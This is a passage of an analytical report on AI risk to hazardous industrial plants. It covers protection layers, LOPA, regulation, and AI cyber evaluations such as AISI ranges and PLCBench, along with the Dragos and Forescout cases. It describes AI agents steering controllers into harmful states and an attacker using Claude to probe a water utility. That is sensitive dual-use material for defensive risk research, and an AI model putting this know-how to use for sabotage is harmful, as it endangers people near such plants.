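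No published estimate covers such a project, but the review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of the scale. Six people worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and their task was only to examine an existing argument. A joint exercise would take more work because it needs participants, a fictional plant and several kinds of specialist.

The most likely failure is that each team assumes the other has dealt with the difficult part, so one named person should have to sign the whole claim. The exercise may also understate the danger, since volunteers work for a few days and real attackers can take months. A joint claim about chemical plants would not cover a dam or a railway unless the developer wrote another.

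### An outcome threshold for any route

Under an outcome threshold based on deaths, a developer might decide to act if a model materially increased the chance that someone could kill a given number of people by sabotaging an industrial site, whether by computer, by hand or with an insider's help. A central risk team would list the possible methods of sabotage and commission specialists to test each one.

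*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what such a test should record, including the harmful outcome, the tools the attacker already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human work and physical constraints that remain. This list suits the plant well, because an evaluator who had to name the bottleneck could not treat a browser exploit as evidence that the model could help someone tamper with a relief valve.

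Meta's framework is a partial precedent for an outcome threshold. In the 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute compared with other companies' rules, Meta sorted outcomes into cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so a chemical release caused by a cyberattack on a plant could still fit neither category. An outcome threshold would avoid this gap only if it applied regardless of domain.

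Mylius's preferred method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, could help the risk team find routes. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They map who or what controls the system, then check each control action for four problems: it doesn't happen when needed, it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. If they applied this method to a plant's emergency shutdown, they would identify the possibility of a disabled SIS even if nobody remembered Triton.

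The effort need not be enormous. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to fewer major incidents, by at least four, had they been found earlier. But that pilot concerned the reliability of computer services, which Google's engineers already knew well. A study of chemical plants would need outside experts and would have no natural end, because the number of routes has no fixed limit.

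The weakness of an outcome threshold is that it depends on an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that cyber and CBRN harms result from sequences that involve the attacker's behaviour and targets with very different defences, and that benchmark thresholds do not establish a system's absolute risk. A developer that can't estimate the absolute risk would have to rely on judgement, and it has a commercial interest in judging the risk to be low. The wording of a threshold also matters a great deal. Meta's rule for stopping development applies only if the model can "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario, and a company could almost always point to some other way of carrying out the attack.

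### A separate domain

The fourth remedy is a separate cyber-physical domain, run by a permanent team of control engineers, process safety engineers and security specialists. It could cover explosions, dams and railways as well as toxic gas, and the team would be clearly responsible for all of them.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act has something like this category. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces a list of risks that international work has identified, with separate entries for CBRN, offensive cyber abilities, and the effects of interaction and tool use. The last entry includes "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure". However, control of physical systems is an example in a preamble, and the EU's Code of Practice did not make it one of the four risks that developers must always assess.

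Researchers have also put the harm in an existing domain. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a system for testing AI agents, has a CBRN category called "cyber physical critical infrastructure harm", which covers cyber-enabled or physical attacks that damage critical infrastructure or "trigger CBRN-related incidents". The hypothetical release fits this definition well. The harm can therefore be named without creating a new domain, though a category on a research platform does not bind any developer.

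A separate domain would permanently add the most work, because the new team would repeat some of the cyber team's work on entry and movement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies typically monitored only two to four domains, so a small developer that added a fifth might cover all of them less thoroughly. The new boundaries would also create disputes. An attack that cuts the power to a hospital could belong to the cyber domain or the cyber-physical one, and if developers didn't settle which, both domains would again leave the harm out.

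For the hypothetical release, the joint claim is the best of the four, because it directly supplies the missing step in the safety argument and uses staff that large developers mostly have. It would work better with an OT scenario, which would provide the claim's evidence about access. An outcome threshold is more ambitious and might catch attacks that nobody has listed, but it requires risk estimates that developers do not yet know how to make.

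### Whether a catch-all review is enough

Developers can reply that this argument takes the domains too literally, because the domains are working lists and no list of risks will ever be complete. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to amend domains and add new ones as the evidence changes. It reports that some developers also study how people use their models after release and consult experts from fields outside the current domains. Google says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk, as signatories of the EU's Code must. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that developers repeat the Code's process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. An expert could raise industrial sabotage in any of these reviews.

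The point about completeness is fair. Goemans and his colleagues wrote that uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. If a critic demanded proof that no path was missing, no developer could provide it, and chemical companies do not provide such proof either.

But a catch-all review works only if someone thinks of the scenario, and there is little sign that developers search for scenarios in an organised way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it "extremely likely" that evaluations at that time would overlook important threats. Tests have improved since then, but better tests do not by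 themselves add new threats to the list developers consider.

Monitoring after a model's release is also a poor substitute when the harm is of this kind. It suits fraud or spam, where a developer can notice the first cases and respond, but here the first case anyone notices may be a toxic release. The template by Goemans and his colleagues lists the general problem, that harm could arrive faster than monitoring can detect it, as a weakness of its own argument.

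The catch-all would be most convincing for a danger that nobody could have foreseen. Attacks on industrial safety systems have been public knowledge since 2017, so developers have had time to include them or explain why not. Such explanations are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 more than 10 percent for documenting why they had excluded a risk. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including risks, but did not explain how the excluded risks failed to meet those criteria.

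Outsiders can establish that the published arguments have a gap, but not whether the underlying work has one too. A developer could settle much of the doubt by briefly stating that it had examined attacks on hazardous plants, which team was responsible, and whether the tests covered process knowledge.

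## The view that plant operators and infrastructure regulators should carry the risk

An attacker can cause a toxic release only if the plant's own protections fail to stop it, whether the attacker's help comes from an AI model, a textbook or a disloyal engineer. People who hold this view conclude that the plant's owner and its regulators should carry most of the responsibility. A relief valve still works if an AI developer has overlooked a model's dangerous abilities. It also guards against equipment failures and operator mistakes, which no restriction on an AI model can do.

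Wyman's *Consider the consequences*, a paper from the Idaho National Laboratory, makes a similar argument. An attack on industrial controls starts digitally, but its most serious effects are physical, so Wyman recommends adding physical protections as well as targeting digital defences better.

### Layers of protection

Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so that one failure should not be enough to hurt anyone.

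| Layer | What it does | Can an intruder in the control systems defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | Limits how much dangerous material is present, or how hot or pressurised it can get | No |
| Ordinary control | Keeps the process within its normal range | Yes |
| Alarms and operators | Warn staff, who then correct the problem | Usually, because the alarms appear on the same displays |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Shuts the process down at a set limit | Yes, if he can reach it |
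| Relief valves and rupture discs | Release excess pressure mechanically | No |
| Containment | Holds spilled material, for example behind a wall around a tank | No |
| Emergency response | Warns and evacuates people | Partly, since false readings can delay it |

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether these layers are enough protection against a particular accident. They estimate how often an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, will occur, then multiply that by the probability that each layer fails when needed. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bridges and Dowell, who helped originate the method, think engineers have probably done several million of these analyses.

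Suppose a control fault raises the pressure in a vessel of toxic gas to a dangerous level once every 10 years. Operators miss the alarm or respond too late one time in 10. The SIS fails to act one time in 100. The relief valve, which sends the gas to equipment that neutralises it, also fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of a release is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year, or once in a million years.

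None of these layers is exceptionally reliable. The low figure comes from multiplying them.

Protection layers can fail more often than the analysis assumes. Bridges and colleagues complain that many companies take failure probabilities from a list without checking them against their own equipment. Many relief valves, for instance, have an isolation valve next to them that maintenance staff can close. Studies at several companies found that the relief valves failed 0.1 to 2 percent of the time, but that staff had mistakenly left the isolation valve closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even though it was tagged as open. The committee behind an industry guideline therefore decided that sites should assume a relief valve with this arrangement fails one time in 10 until they prove otherwise or install something more reliable. With that figure, the release in the example becomes ten times as likely.

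### How one intruder changes the calculation

Engineers can multiply the probabilities only if the layers fail independently, as Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains. That is a fair assumption for many accidents, since a worn relief valve does not make an operator less attentive. But O'Brien (2023) points out in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* that a single attack can compromise several layers that a safety assessment treats as independent. The intruder at the Saudi plant, for example, had access to the ordinary controls before reaching the SIS.

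Suppose that once in 1,000 years an intruder takes over both the control system and the SIS of the plant in the example. The intruder raises the pressure, hides the alarm and prevents the shutdown, leaving only the relief valve. The frequency of a release by this route is 0.001 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years. That is ten times as often as accidental releases, although the intrusion is 100 times rarer than the control fault. An analyst who treated the layers as independent would estimate one release in 100 million years, underestimating the frequency by a factor of 1,000.

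If an AI model made such intrusions ten times as common, the release would become ten times as common. Adding a second mechanical safeguard that failed one time in 100 would cut the release's frequency a hundredfold, provided that the two safeguards did not fail for the same reason. The attacker's choice of AI model would not affect that reduction. This is the main quantitative argument for acting at the plant.

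In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) made a more detailed calculation for a simulated chemical reactor with real industrial controls at Qatar University. The hazard was an overflow that could kill two or more people. Ordinary LOPA, which ignores attacks, required an SIS that reduced the risk by a factor of 113. They then assumed that an attacker had a 0.3 percent chance of compromising the SIS directly, and about a 4 percent chance of getting into it from the ordinary controls after taking those over. Under these assumptions, the required factor rose to about 500.

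Their equations also imply that if the chance of a successful direct attack on the SIS exceeded about 0.7 percent, no SIS could have met the safety target, however reliable its hardware. The exact figure means little, because the probabilities were illustrative and researchers disagree about how to estimate them. But if security is weak enough, a plant can't compensate by buying more reliable equipment, and the engineers who specify that equipment may never see the security assessment.

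### Safeguards that contain no software

Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a way to find the accident scenarios in which an intruder could defeat every safeguard. Plants already have a list of scenarios from their process hazard analysis, in which a team of engineers works through what could go wrong in each part of the process. For each scenario, a reviewer asks whether an intruder could both cause the initiating event and defeat all the safeguards. If so, the plant must either secure its control system to a level that fits the consequences or add a safeguard that the intruder cannot reach.

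His example is a reactor that overheats if a flow of cooling gas stops. Computers ran the cooling, both operator alarms, and the automatic shutdown, so an intruder could have defeated them all. A relief valve would not help, because the danger is runaway heat. In one version, the resulting toxic cloud kills several people outside the site. In that version, the plant would need the highest of four security levels, which most plants could not reach without difficult and expensive changes.

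Marszal's solution is to duplicate the shutdown in analogue electronics. A second temperature sensor feeds a relay, which closes the same shutdown valve without any software. The relay will still act even if an intruder takes over every computer in the plant. Marszal's example is very close to the hypothetical attack, and it shows how a modest piece of equipment can block an attacker who has excellent help with both hacking and chemistry.

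The method rules out scenarios too easily, because the reviewer drops one as soon as a single safeguard is out of the intruder's reach, even if that safeguard is a relief valve that may fail one time in 10. An intruder can also cause several faults at once, and engineers may have sized the valve for only one of them. Marszal is president of Kenexis, a consultancy that promotes the method, so an independent test of how many dangerous scenarios it misses would be useful.

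### What the rules require about deliberate attack

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries, strongly recommends separating the SIS completely from the ordinary controls. Tantawy and colleagues note that many plants still link the two to exchange data. The standard now requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group. Kenexis describes the clause on deliberate attack as part of the standard's expansion after 2016.

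IEC 62443, the companion standard for industrial security, sets the four security levels that Marszal uses. Level 1 covers casual exposure. Level 2 assumes an attacker with simple means and generic skills. Level 3 assumes moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control, and level 4 assumes the same skills with extended resources. An AI model could undermine these distinctions by giving someone with generic skills a good command of industrial control. A plant that chose level 2 would then no longer have the protection it planned for, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

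In the EU, chemical plants come under separate laws on accidents and on computer security. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, requires operators of the most hazardous sites to produce a safety report showing that they have identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. The report must cover causes inside and outside the site, which is broad enough to include an intruder. NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, requires companies in listed sectors, including chemicals, to manage risks to their computer systems and report significant incidents, though it generally exempts small companies. A plant could comply with both directives through two teams that never compare their scenarios, and an AI developer's cyber and CBRN teams might also fail to compare theirs.

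US process safety rules require sites with large amounts of listed chemicals to analyse their hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets these rules to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency sets them to protect people nearby. But according to Marszal, an ordinary hazard analysis typically doesn't consider that an attacker could have disabled all the safeguards. Lamar University's *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* likewise finds that traditional methods were not designed for process disturbances caused by cyberattacks. A site can therefore do the required analysis properly and still overlook the risk of a cyberattack.

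The only US programme that dealt directly with deliberate attacks on chemical sites ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. Under the programme, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards and begun in 2007, high-risk sites had to meet 18 security standards, including one on cybersecurity. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, was supposed to inspect the sites every two years and could order corrections. The programme was still discontinued when GAO, the congressional auditor, published *Chemical Security* on 8 September 2026, although the trade publisher 3E reports that leaders of chemical industry associations have pushed to revive it.

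When it ended, the programme covered about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Facility owners now decide what security they need, and CISA cannot require assessments or enforce corrections. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and the agency has cut back on on-site assessments, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and help after cyber incidents. GAO cites an official estimate that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of facilities that use high-risk chemicals.

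The programme also addressed insiders, whom an AI developer's safeguards against hacking can miss. It checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. Companies cannot consult that list themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree. GAO also noted that such a scheme could raise complex legal issues. Watchlist checks would still miss a disgruntled engineer with no terrorist ties.

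### Guidance on AI inside the plant

Plant owners are also installing AI themselves. In December 2025, CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which agencies from six other countries helped to write. The guidance is for infrastructure operators that use AI in or alongside operational technology (OT), for example to predict when a generator will need repair. It mainly covers the operator's own systems and contains little about outsiders who use a chatbot to plan an attack.

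Its list of risks therefore includes accidents with no attacker. A model can become less accurate after a plant changes its production process, because the sensor readings no longer match the data the model was trained on. False alarms can distract operators and lead them to make errors. A large language model can invent plausible but false information, and CISA concludes that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Staff who rely on AI may also lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

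These problems can weaken several layers of protection at once. If one AI tool advises on the settings and also decides when to raise an alarm, a single error could push the process towards danger and keep the operator from noticing. CISA also warns that tighter coupling between actions increases the risk of cascading failure. So a calculation that assumes the layers fail independently can be wrong even without an intruder, for example when an AI agent changes a setting by mistake.

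CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved and to ensure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual operation. It prefers designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. It also advises owners to test an AI system away from live equipment first. The advice is voluntary. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* quotes a security vendor's warning that protections in industrial plants lag behind official advice, though a vendor has an interest in making that claim.

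### What plant regulators and AI developers cannot see

Critics object that plant regulators cannot control the release of AI models, one of the main things that could change the risk. Chemical safety inspectors have no authority over AI companies, and they normally cannot test an unreleased model, see the developer's private results or limit who uses it. Yet the operators of the plants they inspect may have chosen their security level on the assumption that few attackers understand industrial control. A developer can make that assumption false everywhere in one day by releasing a model, while a plant may have to wait for its next planned outage before a new safeguard can be fitted.

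The objection is stronger for small operators. An operator that leaves its controllers open to the internet, as some US water utilities had before the attacks of July 2026, is unlikely to commission a review of every accident scenario, even though some water works store chlorine. Larger companies overlook risks too. Bridges and colleagues think a company should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but they estimate that the industry actually records about two. If they are right, many owners do not know how often their layers of protection have already failed.

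Proponents of this view reply that developers cannot inspect the plants that users ask about. If someone asks a model how a reactor behaves when its cooling stops, the developer usually cannot tell whether the reactor exists, whether it has an analogue shutdown system or whether anyone lives downwind. If the model refused to answer, an attacker could try another company's model or download one.

Developers could ask owners for more information, but collecting it would create a new danger. CISA warns that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for a long time. It adds that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker design a more targeted physical effect. A developer that held such files for thousands of plants would become an attractive target.

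The reply is convincing about the last barrier, because an analogue shutdown works even if the people who fitted it know nothing about AI, while a developer's restrictions depend on recognising the misuse. It is less convincing as a reason to leave developers out. Owners would need years to refit every vulnerable site, and some would not do it unless the law required it. A restriction on a widely used model takes effect for all those sites immediately, though only against attackers who depend on that model.

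### Who would do what

Under the plant-first proposal, operators would review every scenario that could kill people outside the site. Wherever an intruder could defeat all the other safeguards, they would fit at least one that doesn't rely on software. Regulators would require the review, inspect the equipment and pay particular attention to small sites. In the US this would probably need new legislation, because CISA has lost its power to require assessments of chemical sites. Developers would have a supporting role, for example by reporting suspected attacks and giving defenders early access to capable models.

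People who want developers to carry more of the risk accept that owners must maintain their own valves and shutdown systems. They would also require developers to measure how much each model helps with an industrial attack, and to restrict it if the help is substantial. This would help protect weak plants until they improve, and small operators that may never do so.

The two proposals are compatible, but neither provides a way for developers to warn owners. Developers can find out that a new model gives unskilled people industrial control skills, and owners can find out which of their scenarios depend entirely on software. Somebody has to tell owners what developers have found in time for them to act, without publishing a guide for attackers. CISA is the obvious body to do this in the US, but the chemical companies that GAO interviewed said they no longer knew whom to contact there.

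## Whether cyber tests measure the ability to cause physical effects

Developers can warn plant owners about a model's industrial skills only if someone has measured those skills. Most published cyber tests measure how well a model breaks into computers and networks. A few newer tests include industrial equipment and give some idea of whether a model that is good at hacking is also good at making a physical process go wrong.

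### What developers test

The Frontier Model Forum treats five abilities as signs of a dangerous cyber model, and all of them, such as discovering unknown flaws and writing complex malware, concern computers. The skills it lists as currently tested by evaluators also focus on computers: reconnaissance, social engineering, malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using common security tools, and network operations. Reconnaissance could in principle include studying a chemical process, but the Forum describes it as gathering information about a system, network or organisation to find its weaknesses.

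The Forum also lists nine public benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that its members have cited in their reports on models. Only SECURE (2024), which Amazon cited, appears to be built around industrial control systems. It mainly tests knowledge and reasoning about security, so a high score would not show that a model could operate a controller. The other eight cover topics such as software flaws, hacking puzzles and threat intelligence, though some may include a few industrial questions. One of the most widely cited, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model repairs ordinary software.

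The Forum says developers may run cyber evaluations to test whether a model could help someone target critical infrastructure. These benchmarks can provide only part of the evidence needed. But the Forum's list is incomplete and developers also run private tests, so some developers may have studied industrial attacks without publishing the results.

### The Cooling Tower range

The best-known public test with an industrial component is Cooling Tower, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an attack over many steps, and it focuses on operational technology (OT). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI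 estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, on both ranges. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. No model had finished that range before.

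Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range meant to measure skill at attacking industrial systems. The model had to get through the range's IT sections first and got stuck there, so the attempt measured its ability to hack office systems instead. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, making it the first model to complete both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

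Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. Even at a 30 percent success rate, an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At a monitored plant, however, a failed attempt might get him detected and removed from the system.

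AISI's ranges do not test whether a model could cause physical effects in a real attack. The model starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so the test is easier than a real attack.

The token limit may have made Cooling Tower harder. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) found that scores in several fields, including cybersecurity, rose substantially when models had much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Although the study used The Last Ones and not Cooling Tower, its results suggest that a model may fail an industrial range only because it runs out of tokens. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better on its ranges with more than 100 million tokens.

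Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, which shows that it could get through the IT sections of an undefended network and complete an attack on simulated industrial systems without human help. This is weaker evidence that it understood an industrial process. AISI measures progress by steps along a route that its designers planned, so they had already chosen the final action. Someone attacking a real plant has to work out which action would be dangerous and whether the plant's protection systems would stop it. Cooling Tower would test this knowledge only if its last steps required the model to predict how the process would respond.

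### Later results on a company network

AISI does not seem to have published a Cooling Tower result for GPT-6 Astra or for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It has tested Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on another range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave this network stronger protections than its earlier ranges had and did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

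Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra still took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The conditions again favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no security staff were responding, and a setup error let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

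Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, but the result is relevant to industrial plants because Mythos Preview had stalled in the IT part of Cooling Tower in April. A model as good as Astra would probably get through that part. As more models do, skill at hacking office networks will be a less useful measure of which ones could endanger a plant, and skill at the steps after the break-in will matter more.

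### PLCBench and the state of the process

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested those later steps in *PLCBench*. They point out that AISI's ranges include industrial scenarios but are not scored primarily on lasting physical effects. In *PLCBench*, an AI agent starts with network access to a programmable logic controller (PLC), and success depends on what then happens to the process the PLC controls. They believe it is the first test to combine autonomous agents, real controllers and a simulated process that responds to them.

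The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulated tanks and heaters. They told the agent what the process was and which harmful state to cause, such as an excessive temperature, but not how to communicate with the controller or which of the controller's values affected the process. The agent had to find this out, produce the harmful state and hold it for 30 seconds, within one hour and 100 actions. A separate program recorded the state of the process, so the agent could not earn credit just by claiming success.

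Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The agent found the controller's service | 191 |
| It read data from the controller | 142 |
| The controller accepted a change | 141 |
| The change was to a value used in running the process | 137 |
| The process stayed in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
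| The process stayed in the full target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The controller accepted a change from the agents in 59 percent of runs, but the agents succeeded by the physical measure in 31 percent. A test that stopped at the controller would therefore have nearly doubled the apparent success rate.

In 98 runs, the agent failed to read any data from the controller. Almost all of these runs involved two of the four PLCs, which most of the models could not communicate with properly. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that mattered to the process but did not achieve the full result. Some agents could not move the process far enough, while others pushed it into an abnormal state but could not keep it there because the control program counteracted their changes.

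GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had much less difficulty with the physical part and succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. Once it had changed a relevant value, it reached the target in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. Cyber and physical skills can diverge, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It changed a relevant value in 23 runs and disturbed the process in 20 of them, but reached the full target in only five.

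The agents also did better when Zhou and colleagues let them see more of what was happening inside the process, in a comparison on two of the PLCs. The agents could already read data from these controllers in every run, so the early stages had little room for improvement, but the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44 to 64 percent. An intruder who steals detailed operating data may therefore become more dangerous even if their hacking skills stay the same.

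The models' scores may understate their ability. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so a low score could partly reflect a model's safeguards. The one-hour limit was also short compared with the time a patient attacker would have. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra.

However, the test left out much of what protects a real plant. Each setup had a single controller, so the agent did not have to defeat a separate safety instrumented system (SIS). No operators intervened, and the simplified simulation did not cover equipment damage or effects across a whole plant.

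The researchers also told the agents which state to aim for. In the hypothetical chemical release, knowing that state is a large part of the process knowledge an attacker needs. GPT-5.5's result is good evidence that a general model can learn to steer an unfamiliar process towards a known target. It does not show that the model could have identified the target from a plant's drawings, or found a failure that relief valves and containment would not stop.

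### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

Attackers have already used AI models against organisations with industrial equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly scripts written by AI, that another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered. Dragos concentrated on the intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey.

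The attacker compromised the utility's office network in January. Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote and repeatedly revised a 17,000-line program that used publicly known techniques to explore the network and collect data. The GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Dragos estimates that the AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours.

While surveying the network, Claude found a server that linked the office systems to OT. It identified the server as a possible way to reach the plant, although nobody had given it any background on industrial systems. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT.

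Claude helped by identifying a target that the attacker might have missed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had meaningful OT knowledge or had originally planned to attack industrial equipment. A developer that tested its model only on a list of software flaws could overlook this kind of help. A realistic reconnaissance test might detect it, but only if the simulated network included industrial equipment.

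In the trade press, Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) interprets the case more strongly, arguing that a model able to recognise an industrial gateway supplies exactly the knowledge whose absence has kept such attacks rare. But the article describes that knowledge as an understanding of what would break a machine. An attacker benefits from knowing that a server leads to a water plant, but cannot infer from this what would happen if a pump ran too fast. Dragos is more cautious, saying that current models provide no new OT-specific capabilities but make OT more visible to intruders already in the office network.

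US agencies said in an August 2026 advisory that attackers were using AI to generate scripts for exploiting industrial controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the advisory's assessment that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later operational effects. The reported help from AI came before any physical damage.

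### The Forescout experiment

In September 2026 the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help attack a controller itself. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Forescout's researchers used Claude in a test environment. They started with an exploit that already worked on one PLC and had the model adapt it to another from the same manufacturer. The adapted exploit let them run code of their choice on the second device. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took eight hours and 32 minutes and that using the model cost about $536.

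Forescout says the model needed significant input from its researchers, who had to guide it past dead ends and false leads. Their attempt to extend the exploit left the PLC unusable. Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and need for expertise would probably make such attacks less attractive than easier alternatives for now.

A cost of $536 would not deter a serious attacker, so the expertise is the more important obstacle. The experiment also shows that scoring such tests by broken equipment would not distinguish a skilful agent from a clumsy one. The ruined controller was physical damage of a sort, but it happened by accident and didn't give anyone control of a process. At a working plant, the same error might have only caused a shutdown and exposed the intruder, as happened with Triton.

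### Whether hacking skill predicts physical damage

Past attacks show that control over equipment does not always lead to lasting harm. CSET's 2020 study *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* discusses CRASHOVERRIDE, malware that Russian military intelligence used against Kyiv's power system. The malware manipulated industrial processes and cut the power for several hours, but did no lasting damage. The study also notes that Israel successfully defended a municipal water treatment plant against an industrial attack by Iran in early 2020. Neither outcome depended only on the attackers' skill at breaking into computers.

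Two recent cases seem to show the value of process knowledge. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed the valve settings in a refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, contained an error that made it delete itself before it could do anything. Its function for altering the plant's operation was also unfinished. Help Net Security attributes the difference in outcome entirely to knowledge of the machinery.

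The article's view is too simple. It infers the refrigeration intruder's expertise from the damage, but someone who changed settings without understanding them might also have ruined the compressors. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of an ordinary programming error, which a model with no knowledge of water treatment might have corrected. The unfinished function is better evidence for the article's view, although the developers may have lacked time or skill with industrial protocols as well as knowledge of the process.

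Hacking skill mattered little in another campaign. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has reached internet-exposed controllers without an exploit and has manipulated the data shown to operators.

Some evidence still suggests that general hacking skill is a useful predictor of the ability to cause physical effects. The newer version of Mythos Preview improved on both the corporate range and the industrial one. GPT-5.5, which could finish the corporate range, was also by far the best model in PLCBench. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent completed 32 of the 34 challenges in a 2025 OT security contest run by Dragos, without human help. This is the company's own account, and the challenges were puzzles, but it suggests that the security side of OT is not out of reach for AI.

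These results cover only a few models, and many of their abilities probably improved together. The results therefore do not show that better hacking skills caused the better physical results. GPT-5.5 may have done well in PLCBench because it is good at following evidence and correcting its mistakes, which would help with almost any long task.

Current evidence supports using hacking tests to predict whether a leading general model can reach and command industrial equipment. PLCBench adds some evidence that such a model can then steer a simple process towards a harmful state. No published result appears to show whether a model can choose a dangerous state for a complex plant and overcome separate layers of protection. Developers should therefore run an industrial test on a model that scores high on hacking tests, and also on one that scores low but has strong engineering knowledge.

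### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would combine AISI's long attacks with PLCBench's scoring method. Testers would build a fictional plant with an office network, controllers, a separate safety instrumented system and mechanical protection. They would give the agent a general harmful goal without saying which process state would achieve that goal. A simulator would calculate the result, and the agent would succeed only if the simulated plant lost containment of a dangerous material.

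The testers could find out which skill was holding the agents back by giving them help with each skill, separately and together. One group of agents would start outside the plant network with no help. A second would start inside it, a third would start outside with a process engineer's notes on which failures would be dangerous, and a fourth would start inside with the notes.

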